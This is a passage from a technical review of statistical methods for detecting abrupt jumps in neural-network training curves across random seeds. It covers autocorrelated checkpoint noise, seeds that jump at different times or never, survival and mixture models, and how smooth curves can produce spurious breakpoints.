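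An offset can also create a false jump in the average when a seed drops out of the sample partway through training. In *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), three of eight models trained from different seeds failed to converge. The five that converged ended with perplexities (a measure of prediction error) between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended with 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The average is 22.7 over all eight and 19.2 over the five. If the three failed runs had crashed just before the last checkpoint, average perplexity would have fallen by 3.5 in a single interval even if no model had changed.

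Oskin avoided the false jump by excluding failed runs entirely, using a quality criterion fixed before the main measurements. The result describes only runs that converge, so the report should include the number that did not. Missing evaluations cause the same problem as crashes, because the average changes whenever the set of seeds with scores changes.

### The cost of wandering

The simplest model of wandering is a first-order autoregression, or AR(1). Each deviation equals ρ times the previous one plus fresh noise, so deviations k checkpoints apart have correlation ρ^k. The average of n such deviations, each with variance σ², has variance

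(σ²/n) · [1 + 2·Σ (1 − k/n)·ρ^k],

where the sum runs over k from 1 to n − 1. When n is large, the sum approaches ρ/(1 − ρ), and the bracket approaches

1 + 2ρ/(1 − ρ) = (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

At ρ = 0.9 this factor is 19, so 100 checkpoints are worth about five independent ones.

A change of slope is a contrast between weighted averages over long stretches of the curve, so wandering inflates its variance in much the same way. Romano, Rigaill and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise*, derived a bound on how often noise alone improves a fit when the analyst has assumed the wrong correlations. Applied to one breakpoint at a fixed position, it says that the chance of gaining G nats is at most

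P(Z² > 2G/f),

where Z is a standard normal variable and f is the largest factor by which the true correlations can inflate the variance. For AR(1) noise, f is always below (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ).

The relevant gain G is 16.4 nats, the default prior penalty for one breakpoint at a named checkpoint. At ρ = 0.9, 2G/f = 32.8/19 = 1.73, which is 1.31². A normal variable falls outside ±1.31 about 19% of the time. With independent noise, it would have to fall outside ±5.73 to produce the same gain.

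| Lag-one correlation ρ | Variance factor | Chance of a 16.4-nat gain from noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.7 | 5.7 | 1 in 60 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 in 5 |

For simplicity, this calculation treats σ as known and ρ as constant. It also uses the limiting factor, but for a breakpoint halfway through 100 checkpoints the exact factor at ρ = 0.9 is about 12, which makes the chance roughly one in ten. The calculation also omits the prior on the mean heights. With ten seeds, including it adds about 3.4 nats to the penalty and lowers the chance from one in five to about 15%. However, the table assumes the position was chosen in advance, and searching over 98 positions raises the chance that noise produces a breakpoint.

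Simulations by Fang and Siegmund confirm the direction of the effect for mild correlation. With 100 observations and a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives, their test had a false positive rate of 3.3% when the noise was independent and 12% when the true correlation was 0.3 but the test assumed zero. Their results for strong correlation are harder to reconcile with the formula. When the true correlation was 0.9 and the test assumed 0.4, they report a rate of only 3.6%.

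More seeds do not solve the problem. Averaging ten seeds divides the variance of the persistent noise by ten, but it also divides the model's assumed variance by ten, so their ratio stays the same. Spacing checkpoints more closely makes the problem worse. If the correlation decays by a factor of e every 10,000 steps, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart have ρ = 0.905 and a variance factor of 20. Halving the gap raises ρ to 0.951 and the factor to 40, because the extra checkpoints add almost no information but the model counts them as doubling the evidence.

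The evidence for large jumps remains strong after this correction. The ten-seed example of a rise from 2% to 90% had about 7,400 nats of evidence in its favour. Dividing by 19 leaves 390, still far more than the roughly 31 nats that the priors subtract. Gentle breakpoints, such as a small change of slope on a plateau, are more doubtful.

### Seed variance over the course of training

The spread between seeds also changes during training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied five seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. They measured how far apart two seeds' predictions for the next token were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. Four phases appeared:

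| Training steps | Difference between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | Almost constant | Predicting all tokens about equally |
| 16–256 | Falls sharply | Learning how common each token is |
| 256–2,000 | Rises sharply | Starting to use context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | Settling on more similar predictions |

Runs of the smallest models with different seeds never reconverged and ended about as far apart as they began. The loss fell steadily throughout, so runs can become less alike while they all improve. Fehlauer and colleagues used checkpoints at roughly doubling intervals, so each phase boundary is uncertain by up to a factor of two. They also warn that the learning-rate warm-up overlaps the early phases and may have affected them.

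Two models can make different mistakes and still get the same score, so predictions can diverge across seeds without scores varying. However, Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases in a grammar test. The effect also depends on what a benchmark tests. Predictions of common words and function words such as "the" became similar across seeds, while predictions of rare words ended further apart than they had started.

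Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) found part of this pattern earlier, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*. They trained five models of 124 million parameters and correlated the models' losses on individual tokens at 222 checkpoints. The runs were most alike around step 1,000, when their predictions mostly reflected word frequency. The correlation then dipped before rising for most of the remaining training. It dipped again at about step 500,000, when one run's loss rose temporarily.

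The seeds diverge most sharply between steps 256 and 2,000, a period that includes the start of Pythia's induction-head jump at about step 1,200. Some of the extra spread may come from seeds jumping at different times. A fit that assumes constant noise will give too much weight to scores from this period. Giving each checkpoint its own variance helps, but the shared-curve model has no parameter for correlation between checkpoints, which may also change during training. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the models' internal representations shifted less between consecutive checkpoints as the learning rate fell, so deviations from the curve may well persist longer late in training.

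### Estimating the variance from three seeds

A separate variance for each checkpoint is useful only if the analyst can estimate it. With three seeds and normal noise, the estimate divided by the true variance follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the estimate falls below a tenth of the true variance 9.5% of the time. In a run with 100 checkpoints, about ten will have variance estimates that are at least ten times too small because the values from the three seeds happened to lie close together, and the fitted line will bend to pass through those checkpoints.

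The average of three seeds should miss the true value by more than 1.96 standard errors 5% of the time. If the standard error is estimated from the same three scores, this happens 19% of the time. Misses of more than five standard errors should almost never happen, but in this case they happen 3.8% of the time.

The fungal study pooled 411 strains, which gave it 822 degrees of freedom at each time point. A study of one task could pool neighbouring checkpoints instead. Eleven checkpoints with three seeds nominally give 22 degrees of freedom, but at ρ = 0.9 neighbouring deviations are so similar that the effective number is only about four. Setting β₀ to half the expected variance, which also fixes the units problem, helps because it keeps the variance estimate from three seeds from falling below a third of the expected value.

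Real noise can also violate the assumptions behind these formulas. Using the last 30 checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter model, Heineman and colleagues measured how often a random subset gave nearly the same standard deviation as all 30. On most benchmarks, subsets of five came within 20% of the full set's standard deviation about half the time or less, while subsets of 20 nearly always did. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, no subset of five or ten came that close, and 17% of the subsets of five were off by more than the full set's standard deviation. One aberrant checkpoint would explain the MMLU results, since a random subset of five out of 30 includes any given checkpoint 17% of the time. Because the subsets were random, these results don't show whether noise persists from one checkpoint to the next. If scores are autocorrelated, five consecutive checkpoints will usually underestimate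 the standard deviation.

### Measuring persistence

Replicates let researchers measure persistence directly, by subtracting the average over seeds at each checkpoint and plotting each seed's residuals. Residuals from independent noise cross zero often, those from a persistent offset stay on one side, and those that wander cross only occasionally.

A more precise check takes the difference between a seed's deviations k checkpoints apart and calculates how the variance of that difference grows with k. Romano and colleagues use the same idea to estimate their noise parameters. Offsets cancel. Independent noise gives the same variance at every k, and a linear drift adds a term that grows as k². AR(1) wandering gives

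2σ²(1 − ρ^k),

which rises and then levels off. At ρ = 0.9 it is 0.2σ² for neighbouring checkpoints and 1.3σ² for checkpoints ten apart.

The lag-one correlation alone can understate the effect of persistent noise. If half of the variance is independent test noise and half follows an AR(1) process with ρ = 0.9, the lag-one correlation is 0.45. A pure AR(1) process with that correlation would have a variance factor of 2.6, but the true factor is 10, the average of 1 and 19. At ten checkpoints apart, the correlation is still 0.17, whereas the pure AR(1) formula predicts almost zero.

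Without replicates, a real breakpoint can be mistaken for autocorrelation. To estimate ρ from one run, an analyst usually fits a curve and correlates each residual with the next. If the fitted curve is a straight line but the true curve has a bend, the residuals stay positive for a long stretch, then negative, then positive again. This looks like persistent noise, so the estimate of ρ is too high. The test then allows for more persistent noise than there is, and the real breakpoint becomes harder to detect.

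Fang and Siegmund simulated series of 150 observations with autocorrelated noise. In one example, the true autocorrelation ρ was 0.6 and the slope changed a third of the way through. Their estimate of ρ was 0.76, and the largest value of the test statistic Z was 2.74, just below the threshold of 2.83. With the true ρ, Z was 4.34. Estimating ρ only from observations 65 to 150, after the bend, gave 0.61 and raised Z to 4.31. To do this, the analyst needs a long stretch without breakpoints and has to identify it before testing for them.

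With several seeds, subtracting their average removes the shared curve, including its breakpoints, so a shared bend can't inflate the estimate of ρ. Runs that jump at different times still leave steps in the deviations, which push the estimate up. Removing each seed's own offset causes a smaller error in the other direction, because it makes the noise look less persistent. With 100 checkpoints, a true ρ of 0.9 gives an average estimate of about 0.86, which lowers the variance factor from 19 to 13.

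### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is to model the noise as autocorrelated. A full covariance matrix, which Papastamoulis and colleagues suggest as an extension, has 5,050 distinct entries for 100 checkpoints, far too many to estimate from ten seeds. An AR(1) model needs only a variance and ρ, the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints, but it assumes that checkpoints are evenly spaced. Chang and colleagues saved checkpoints 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 apart at the end. If deviations fade over about 10,000 steps, the correlation between neighbours would fall from 0.99 to 0.08 within one run.

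DeCAFS, the method of Romano and colleagues, models a series as AR(1) noise around an average level that drifts as a random walk between abrupt changes. They tested it on about 4,000 measurements of rock taken down a borehole, where the level should jump at each new layer. A standard method that assumed independent noise reported far too many changes, while DeCAFS divided the series much more plausibly. DeCAFS detects steps in level, not changes of slope, so it suits a jump that happens between two checkpoints but could treat a gradual climb as drift. It also takes a single series, so the analyst has to average the seeds first. Romano and colleagues warn that strong drift and highly autocorrelated noise are hard to tell apart because they produce similar data.

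Sudden steps are easier to detect in persistent noise than in independent noise, because the noise changes less between neighbouring checkpoints. At ρ = 0.9, the difference between neighbouring scores has a standard deviation of 0.45σ, compared with 1.41σ for independent noise. Slow bends are no easier to detect in persistent noise.

A cruder option is to keep the independence model and require more evidence for a breakpoint. In the shared-curve model, this means multiplying each seed's deviation from the average by the square root of the variance factor. At ρ = 0.9 that square root is 4.4, so the assumed variance rises 19-fold while the average curve stays the same. In Romano and colleagues' simulations with steps, a similar increase in the penalty worked surprisingly well up to a correlation of about 0.5, but less well beyond it. Another option is to thin the checkpoints, but keeping every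 twentieth one to lower a correlation of 0.9 to 0.12 leaves only five of 100.

Treating each run as a single observation avoids modeling the correlation. With ten seeds, an analyst can use five to choose the position of the breakpoint, then fit each of the other five separately at that position and apply a t-test to their five changes of slope. The test is valid however long deviations persist within a run, because it compares only whole runs, which are independent, but it has low power. With five test seeds, the average change must be at least 2.78 standard errors from zero to be significant, and with only three seeds and a position fixed in advance, it must be at least 4.30.

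Resampling works on the same principle. The program draws ten seeds at random with replacement, keeps each curve whole, refits the average, and repeats this thousands of times. Drawing checkpoints separately would destroy the correlation between them. The spread of the results gives an interval for each breakpoint and change of slope. A chance bend in the original average will recur in many resamples, so the test is whether the change of slope keeps its sign, not whether the breakpoint reappears. Three seeds allow only ten distinct resamples, and their spread understates the standard error by about 18%. Resampling cannot reveal a kind of run that the original seeds did not include.

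A test on artificial runs without a jump needs noise that persists as it does in the real runs, because with independent noise almost any method would appear to produce few false positives. One way to create such noise is to take each real seed's deviations from the average, flip the sign of the entire deviation curve at random, and add it to a straight line. This preserves both the persistence and the changing variance. Ten seeds give 512 distinct combinations, if two combinations that differ by flipping all ten signs count as one, and the share in which the program reports a breakpoint estimates its false-positive rate. Three seeds give only four combinations, so the analyst has to simulate the noise from a fitted model instead, and the accuracy of the result is limited by the estimate of ρ.

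## Seeds that jump at different times, or never

The shared-curve model also assumes that all seeds bend at the same steps. Papastamoulis and colleagues tested it only with tiny shifts between replicates, but jump times can differ far more between training runs, and some runs never jump.

### An average that no run follows

Suppose ten runs each jump from 0 to 1, the first at step 4,100, the next at 4,300, and so on up to 5,900, with checkpoints every 200 steps. One more run has jumped at each checkpoint from 4,200 to 6,000, so the average rises by 0.1 each time, in a straight line from 0 at step 4,000 to 1 at step 6,000. A fit with two breakpoints places them at exactly those steps, with zero error. But a typical run doesn't change slope at either step. For example, the run that jumps at step 5,100 is flat around both. The average takes 2,000 steps to rise from 0 to 1, while each run does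 so between two neighbouring checkpoints.

The two breakpoints therefore describe the spread of the jump times. If the times follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the average is a smooth S-shaped curve, and a least-squares fit puts the breakpoints about 1.5s before and after the mean jump time. If five runs jump early and five jump late, the average has a plateau at 0.5 and four breakpoints, although each run has a single jump. With more seeds, the average only follows these shapes more closely.

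When a share p of the runs has jumped, the standard deviation between seeds is √(p(1 − p)). It is zero before the first jump and after the last one, and it peaks at 0.5 at step 5,000. A model with a separate variance for each checkpoint treats these differences in timing as measurement noise, so it can fit two breakpoints with high confidence. The only sign of this mistake is a large variance in the middle of the climb.

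Now suppose three of the ten runs never jump. The average settles at 0.7, a level that no run has, and the standard deviation stays at 0.46 for the rest of training.

The variance between seeds offers a simple check. If all scores lie between a lower plateau L and an upper plateau U, and their mean is m, their variance cannot exceed

(m − L)·(U − m).

The variance reaches this limit only when every run is on one plateau or the other. Dividing the observed variance by the limit gives a ratio near 1 for staggered steps and near 0 for a climb that all seeds share. In the ten-run example, the ratio is 1 throughout the ramp. If the ten runs had climbed together with noise of 0.03, it would be 0.004 at the midpoint. Plotting the individual curves is simpler, and an analyst should do it before fitting any shared model.

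### The same problem in the psychology of learning

Psychologists met this problem in studies of animal learning, where averaging over animals hides how quickly many of them go from novice to expert. *Slow or sudden*, a review of that research, notes that Krechevsky objected to group averages in the 1930s and that Estes took up the subject in the 1950s.

Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, illustrated the effect with 50 simulated learners. Each learner jumped instantly from guessing to near-perfect accuracy, but the timing varied widely, so the average curve rose gradually. Jensen (2013), in *Closed-Form Estimation of Multiple Change-Point Models*, gave a real example, in which one person's reaction times dropped suddenly at around trials 2,200 and 4,400. An earlier analysis had fitted the same data with a smooth learning curve, which could not represent either drop.

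A gradual average does not show that the individuals learned abruptly, either. *Revisiting Hebb*, a review of how people learn repeated lists, claims only that an average curve may misrepresent the individual ones. Settling the question requires individual curves, which are easier to measure in neural networks than in people. Smith and Ell's learners answered six questions per block, so their scores moved in steps of a sixth. Researchers can test a saved checkpoint on thousands of questions without training it on them.

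### How much jump times vary

Much of the evidence comes from grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only later, often abruptly, starts to solve new ones. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with only 11,856 parameters to add numbers modulo 10. The loss on unseen problems stayed at the level of guessing and then collapsed. Across ten seeds, the collapse came between about epoch 320 and epoch 760, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

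Seeds can also jump at similar times. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic and repeated ten configurations with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the grokking time was typically 8% of the mean. The largest value, 18%, came from a configuration close to the point where networks stop grokking within the allotted training.

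The learning rate alone can change the spread several-fold. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) gives these results for five seeds at each rate:

| Learning rate | Mean grokking step | Reported spread | Spread relative to mean | Seeds that grokked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | 80 | 10% | 5 of 5 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 150 | 9% | 5 of 5 |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 2,010 | 38% | 5 of 5 |
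| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 10,189 | 29% | 5 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 100,350 | 18,500 | 18% | 4 of 5 |

Agreement between seeds at a rate of 0.001 is a very poor guide to agreement at 0.0005. The mean and spread in the last row are also misleading because they leave out the slowest run.

Language models vary in the same way. Baherwani and colleagues measured when several skills appeared in ten Pythia seeds at each of five model sizes. One task was to finish a repeated string of numbers. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten seeds did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but the timing still varied between seeds.

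They also found a change inside the model that coincided with each jump. For a given seed, they gave the same prompt to the last checkpoint before the jump and the first one after it. They then copied only attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, from the later checkpoint into the earlier one. Copying the patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the gain. So the date of a single run's jump can correspond to an identifiable event in that run, unlike the breakpoints in an average of runs that jump at different times.

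This experiment is somewhat biased towards success, because Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they were testing. When they compared several copying prompts in the largest model, the sets of influential heads overlapped about five times as much as expected by chance, but far from completely. The comparison included only seven of the ten seeds, because the other three failed at least one prompt. Whether a seed counts as having jumped therefore depends partly on which prompt is used to test it.

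### Two clusters of outcomes

Zhao and colleagues trained 200 seeds at each model size, enough to see how results were distributed across seeds. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on longer numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. The two groups remained when the researchers scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which changes continuously as the model improves.

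Their 80 partly re-randomised copies of the pretrained half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B split in the same way after further training on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions from MMLU. One group ended near 0% on MMLU and the other at 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so the groups differed mainly in whether a model had relearned to answer in the required format. The loss on the test questions also had more than one cluster (p < 0.001), but the loss on the training text had only one. A developer who watched only the training loss would not have seen that the seeds had split.

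A further experiment shows why averages should be reported with individual scores. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. A model scored 100% if it always applied the correct grammatical rule and 0% if it always applied a simpler, wrong rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored 0%. An average of 70% would therefore describe the three-layer models well but would not match the score of any six-layer model.

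These results are from the end of training, so they do not show when each run jumped. A run in the lower group may be unable to learn the skill, or it may need more training.

The seed does not always determine the outcome, either. Ootani trained the same 300 seeds twice, using one processor thread and then four. The number of threads changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. This changed whether 49 of the seeds grokked: 28 did so only with four threads and 21 only with one. The total number that grokked rose only slightly, from 74 to 81. A jump time is therefore better treated as a draw from a distribution than as a fixed property of a seed. Ootani leaves open whether larger models are as sensitive to rounding.

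### Fitting each run separately

The most direct alternative to a shared curve is to fit a segmented line to each run and report all the jump times. In the ten-run example, they have a mean of 5,000 and a standard deviation of about 610. If jump times are roughly normal, the 95% interval for the mean runs from 4,570 to 5,430. An evaluator planning tests for the next run needs the 95% interval for that run's jump time, which is much wider, from about 3,560 to 6,440.

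A simpler forecast requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. If the next run comes from the same process as the first ten, its jump is equally likely to rank anywhere from earliest to latest among the eleven. The chance that it jumps later than every previous run is therefore 1 in 11, or about 9%.

Errors in the dates also add to the spread, but with checkpoints 200 steps apart, these errors have a standard deviation of about 58 steps, which is too small to matter here.

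Fitting each seed separately works with any number of seeds, though three are too few to estimate the spread of jump times well. It also requires a rule for runs without a jump, such as a minimum rise in the score. Its main weakness is that each bend has to be visible in a single run, whereas a shared fit can combine weak evidence from runs that bend at the same time.

### Random breakpoints

A random-breakpoint model lies between these two approaches. Each run has its own breakpoint, and all the breakpoints come from one distribution:

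X_tr = a_r + b_r·t + d_r·max(0, t − τ_r) + e_tr,

τ_r ~ N(μ_τ, σ_τ²).

Here r is the run, μ_τ is the average breakpoint and σ_τ is the spread of breakpoints between seeds. The intercept a_r, the slope b_r and the change of slope d_r also vary between runs, and each has its own distribution that all runs share. Setting σ_τ to zero gives every run the same breakpoint again.

For a jump between two plateaus, it is convenient to write the model in terms of the start τ_r and the duration w_r:

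X_tr = L_r + (U_r − L_r)·min(1, max(0, (t − τ_r)/w_r)) + e_tr.

This form separates how long the jump lasts in each run (w_r) from how much its start varies across runs (σ_τ), whereas the average curve mixes the two.

The shared distribution moves uncertain dates towards the average. If a run's own data give a date with standard error e, the model gives that date a weight of roughly

σ_τ²/(σ_τ² + e²)

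and gives the rest of the weight to μ_τ. With σ_τ = 600 and e = 58, the weight is 0.99, so the model returns nearly the same dates as separate fits. For a gentle bend with e = 600, the weight is one half, and the other runs help a great deal.

Most work on these models comes from medicine. Burger, van der Merwe and Lesaffre (2026), in *Population-average trajectories and slopes in smooth random changepoint mixed models*, studied the amount of HIV in the blood of 46 patients after they began treatment. Separate fits to each patient's data worked for 45 of them, and the time of the change from a fast to a slow decline ranged from 0.25 to 2.45 months.

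Burger and colleagues then allowed each patient's bend to be gradual. When a single bend has width 1/κ and the timing of the bends has standard deviation σ_τ, the bend in the average has width

√(σ_τ² + 1/κ²).

With σ_τ = 600 steps, individual bends of width 50 and 300 give average bends of width 602 and 671, so transitions that differ sixfold in sharpness look almost the same in the average. Burger and colleagues also warn against presenting the curve for typical parameter values as the average. With values close to those of the HIV trial, the two curves differed in viral load by a factor of up to 2.6.

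The number of runs is the main limit. *BAyesian Bent-Line Regression model for longitudinal data* (Du, Koscik and colleagues, 2022) developed a similar model for memory decline in ageing and tested it on simulated groups of 100, 500 and 1,000 people. The model's 95% intervals for the breakpoint contained the true value less than 95% of the time at every group size, though they improved as the groups grew. Each simulated person had only three to seven measurements, whereas training studies have a hundred checkpoints per run but perhaps ten runs. That is enough to date each jump well, but the estimate of the spread σ_τ stays uncertain, and with three seeds it depends heavily on the prior.

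Rohloff, Lamm and colleagues (2026), in *BEND*, describe an R package that also estimates the number of breakpoints. Its function `Bayes_PREM` fits

X_tr = β₀r + β₁r·t + Σ β_(k+1)r·max(0, t − γ_kr) + e_tr,

where the sum runs over K breakpoints, γ_kr is the k-th breakpoint of run r, and K is unknown but the same for all runs. The model treats the second breakpoint of one run as the counterpart of the second breakpoint of another. This can be wrong in neural networks. On an artificial task with several parts, Baherwani and colleagues found that different seeds learned the parts in different orders. Fitting the score for each part separately avoids matching one skill's jump with another's.

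### Runs that never jump

A random-breakpoint model gives every run a breakpoint, so a run that never jumps distorts the estimates of μ_τ and σ_τ. A mixture model instead allows several classes of run. In the version by Rohloff and colleagues, each class has its own number of breakpoints and its own average curve, and the program estimates the probability that each run belongs to each class. In the example with three failures, one class would have no breakpoints and the other would have two.

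In an example this clear, sorting the runs by hand gives the same answer as the mixture model. The model is more useful when noise makes it hard to tell a small jump from none, because its estimates account for that uncertainty.

Neither method can estimate the share of failures precisely from a few seeds. If seven of ten runs jump, the 95% interval for the true share that jump is 35% to 93%. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) gives the same kind of interval for its grokking experiments. A result seen in all ten runs is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and one seen in 28 of 30 runs is compatible with a rate from 78% to 99%. Estimating a share of about 70% to within ten points takes roughly 80 seeds, the number Zhao and colleagues used for each Qwen setting.

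### Runs that stop too early

A run that has not jumped by the end of training might have jumped with more training. Statisticians call such a run censored. It still gives a lower limit for the jump time. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, takes that limit into account.

The basic tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each jump, it multiplies the estimated share of runs still waiting by

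1 − 1/n,

where n is the number of runs that were still training and had not yet jumped. Suppose that in the ten-run example a machine failure at step 4,600 stops the two runs that would have jumped at steps 4,900 and 5,500. The jumps at 4,100, 4,300 and 4,500 lower the waiting share to 0.7. Five runs then remain, so the jump at 4,700 multiplies the share by 4/5 and the one at 5,100 by 3/4, leaving 0.42. The estimate is that 58% of runs jump by step 5,200. In the full data, 60% do. Discarding the two stopped runs would have given 62.5%, and counting them as failures would have given 50%.

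The method assumes that the reason a run stops is unrelated to when it would have jumped. This holds when runs stop at a fixed training budget, but not when a developer stops the runs that look unpromising.

Kataria used survival analysis for grokking. Of 356 completed runs, each with different settings, 59 had not grokked after 150,000 steps. He fitted a Weibull model, in which the share of runs still waiting at time t is

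exp(−(t/s)^k).

The scale s depends on the settings. The shape k determines whether a run that hasn't jumped yet becomes more likely to jump as time passes (k above 1) or less likely (k below 1). Kataria interprets the fitted value, k = 1.4, as a sign that a transition speeds up once it has begun, but the data contain only one time per run, which doesn't measure how fast the transition went.

The value k = 1.4 does not measure seed variation either. A Weibull distribution with that shape has a standard deviation of 72% of its mean, nine times the 8% that Kataria found between seeds. Most of the variation modeled as random must come from differences between settings that the model's formula does not capture. Measuring the distribution over seeds requires holding the settings fixed.

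Standard survival models also assume that every run would jump eventually. To allow for permanent failures, the analyst can combine survival analysis with a mixture:

share still waiting at time t = (1 − q) + q·S(t),

where q is the share of runs that can jump at all and S(t) is the waiting curve for those runs. If q is 0.7, the waiting share levels off at 0.3. Estimating q takes runs that continue long after the last jump. If training ends at step 6,000 and the latest jump came at step 5,900, nobody can tell three failures from three slow runs. For the timing of the jumps themselves, the number of runs that jumped matters more than the number of runs that started.

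### Aligning runs on their jumps

Another approach is to align the runs so that each one's jump falls at time zero, then average the curves. For the ten staggered runs, the average shows a single sharp jump instead of a 2,000-step ramp. Psychologists call the result a backward learning curve, and Smith and Ell trace the method to Hayes.

The method is partly circular, because it selects a moment when the score went up and then shows that the score went up. Suppose the true score is 0.5 at two neighbouring checkpoints and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Among runs that score below 0.5 at the first checkpoint and above 0.5 at the second, the average rise is 0.16, all of it due to noise.

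Smith and Ell faced this problem with human learners, whose aligned accuracy rose from about 55% to 96% between one block of six questions and the next. They simulated 676 combinations of true accuracy before and after the jump, 10,000 times each, and applied the same alignment rule to the results. Observed values of 55% and 96% came from simulated learners whose true accuracies were almost exactly 55% and 96%, so the rule had barely exaggerated that jump, though smaller jumps would need more caution.

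An analyst can use half the test questions to date each run's jump, then align the runs at those dates and average their scores on the other half. Chance errors on the first half then cannot create a step in the averaged curve, but the split does not remove real fluctuations in the weights that affect both halves. Alignment works with as few as five or ten seeds, but it discards the spread in timing, so the dates should appear next to the aligned curve.

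### Paths through hidden states

The methods so far assume that runs differ mainly in when they jump, but runs may also take different routes. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, the hidden Markov study mentioned earlier, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained 40 seeds for each task. They fitted the model to 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average size and variance, so that each run became a path through a few hidden states. They used a fifth of the runs to choose the number of states by BIC.

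In modular addition, some runs went straight from the first state to the final one, while others passed through one or two extra states and took longer to generalise. All 40 runs of a standard image classifier followed a single path. When Hu and colleagues removed two components that stabilise the classifier's training, its runs also followed different paths. They also made grokking less sensitive to the seed by adding stabilising components. A curve shared across seeds may therefore fit runs from one training recipe but not from another on the same task.

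Van der Wal and colleagues later applied the method to their 50 Pythia runs, using five states. At 160 million parameters, the second change of state came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 800 steps. At 410 million, it came at step 35,000 with a spread of 24,100, even with the two unstable seeds left out. The method can therefore show when a single set of transition steps cannot represent all the seeds. But the states describe the weights, and van der Wal and colleagues did not establish whether a change of state corresponds to a new ability.

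### When shared breakpoints are adequate

The shared model works well when the jumps are slow compared with the differences in their timing. If each run takes w steps to climb and the starts have standard deviation s, a two-breakpoint fit to the average gives a ramp of length roughly

√(w² + 12s²).

The ramp is 6% too long when s is a tenth of w, 32% too long when s is a quarter of w, and 3.6 times as long as it should be when the two are equal. For the ten sudden jumps, where w is close to zero, the formula gives the 2,000-step ramp.

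Induction heads appear to meet this condition. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the jump began at about 2.5 billion tokens and lasted for about another 2.5 billion. If the starts varied between seeds by 15%, the largest spread in the three-seed runs of Aoyama and colleagues, the shared ramp would be about 13% too long. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two different sets of models.

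The average is also the correct curve for some purposes, even when no run follows it. If three runs in ten never learn a skill, the expected score of a run chosen at random is 0.7. That number is wrong for deciding whether a particular model has the skill, since that model will score either 0 or 1.

Three seeds are too few to estimate a mixture or the shape of a distribution, and they give only a very rough estimate of the spread. It is then most useful to publish all three curves, with a separate jump time for each.

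## Telling a breakpoint from a bend in a smooth curve

Even when every seed follows the same curve, that curve may be smooth. A segmented model can follow a smooth curve only by adding breakpoints, so once the scores are precise enough, a fit to a power law or S-curve will contain breakpoints. The posterior probability of these breakpoints can be close to 1, because the analysis compares segmented lines only with other segmented lines. Papastamoulis and colleagues tested their method on simulated curves made entirely of straight segments, so their results don't show how it handles smooth ones.

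### Why the number of breakpoints grows with the data

Take a short stretch of a smooth curve f, from t₀ to t₀ + h, and join its ends with a straight line, or chord. If the second derivative f″ is roughly constant, the gap between curve and chord at time t is

(|f″|/2)·(t − t₀)·(t₀ + h − t).

The gap is largest halfway along, where it equals h²|f″|/8.

Suppose a run of length T has n scores in total, counting all seeds and checkpoints, with independent noise of standard deviation σ. The stretch then contains nh/T scores, and their average has a standard error of σ/√(nh/T). The curvature becomes detectable when the gap is about as large as this error. Setting the two equal gives

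h^(5/2) = 8σ√T / (|f″|√n).

The longest stretch that one line can cover therefore shrinks as n^(−1/5), and the number of segments, T/h, grows as n^(1/5). Going from 3 seeds to 96 multiplies n by 32, which doubles the number of segments because the fifth root of 32 is 2.

A fixed penalty per breakpoint reduces the number of breakpoints in the best fit, but that number still grows as the fifth root of n. An example is the score 1 − (1 − t)², where t is the share of training completed. Its slope falls steadily from 2 to 0. With K equal segments of length h = 1/K, the best fit has a mean squared error of f″²h⁴/720. For σ = 0.03, this misfit lowers the log-likelihood by 3.1·n/K⁴ nats. The table shows the best K for 100 checkpoints and a penalty of 15 nats per breakpoint, which is about what the default priors of Papastamoulis and colleagues impose in total.

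| Seeds | Segments | Breakpoints | Largest gap between curve and chord (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 5 | 4 | 1.0 |
| 96 | 6 | 5 | 0.7 |

The true number of breakpoints is zero in every row. The chosen number has a posterior probability of about 99% in each, because the next-best number is at least 4 nats worse.

The breakpoints also move as seeds are added. With 3 seeds they fall at one third and two thirds of the run, and with 10 seeds at one quarter, one half and three quarters. A breakpoint at a sharp corner would stay in place, so it is worth repeating the fit on a third of the seeds to see which ones do, though a weak but real corner may drop out of the smaller fit.

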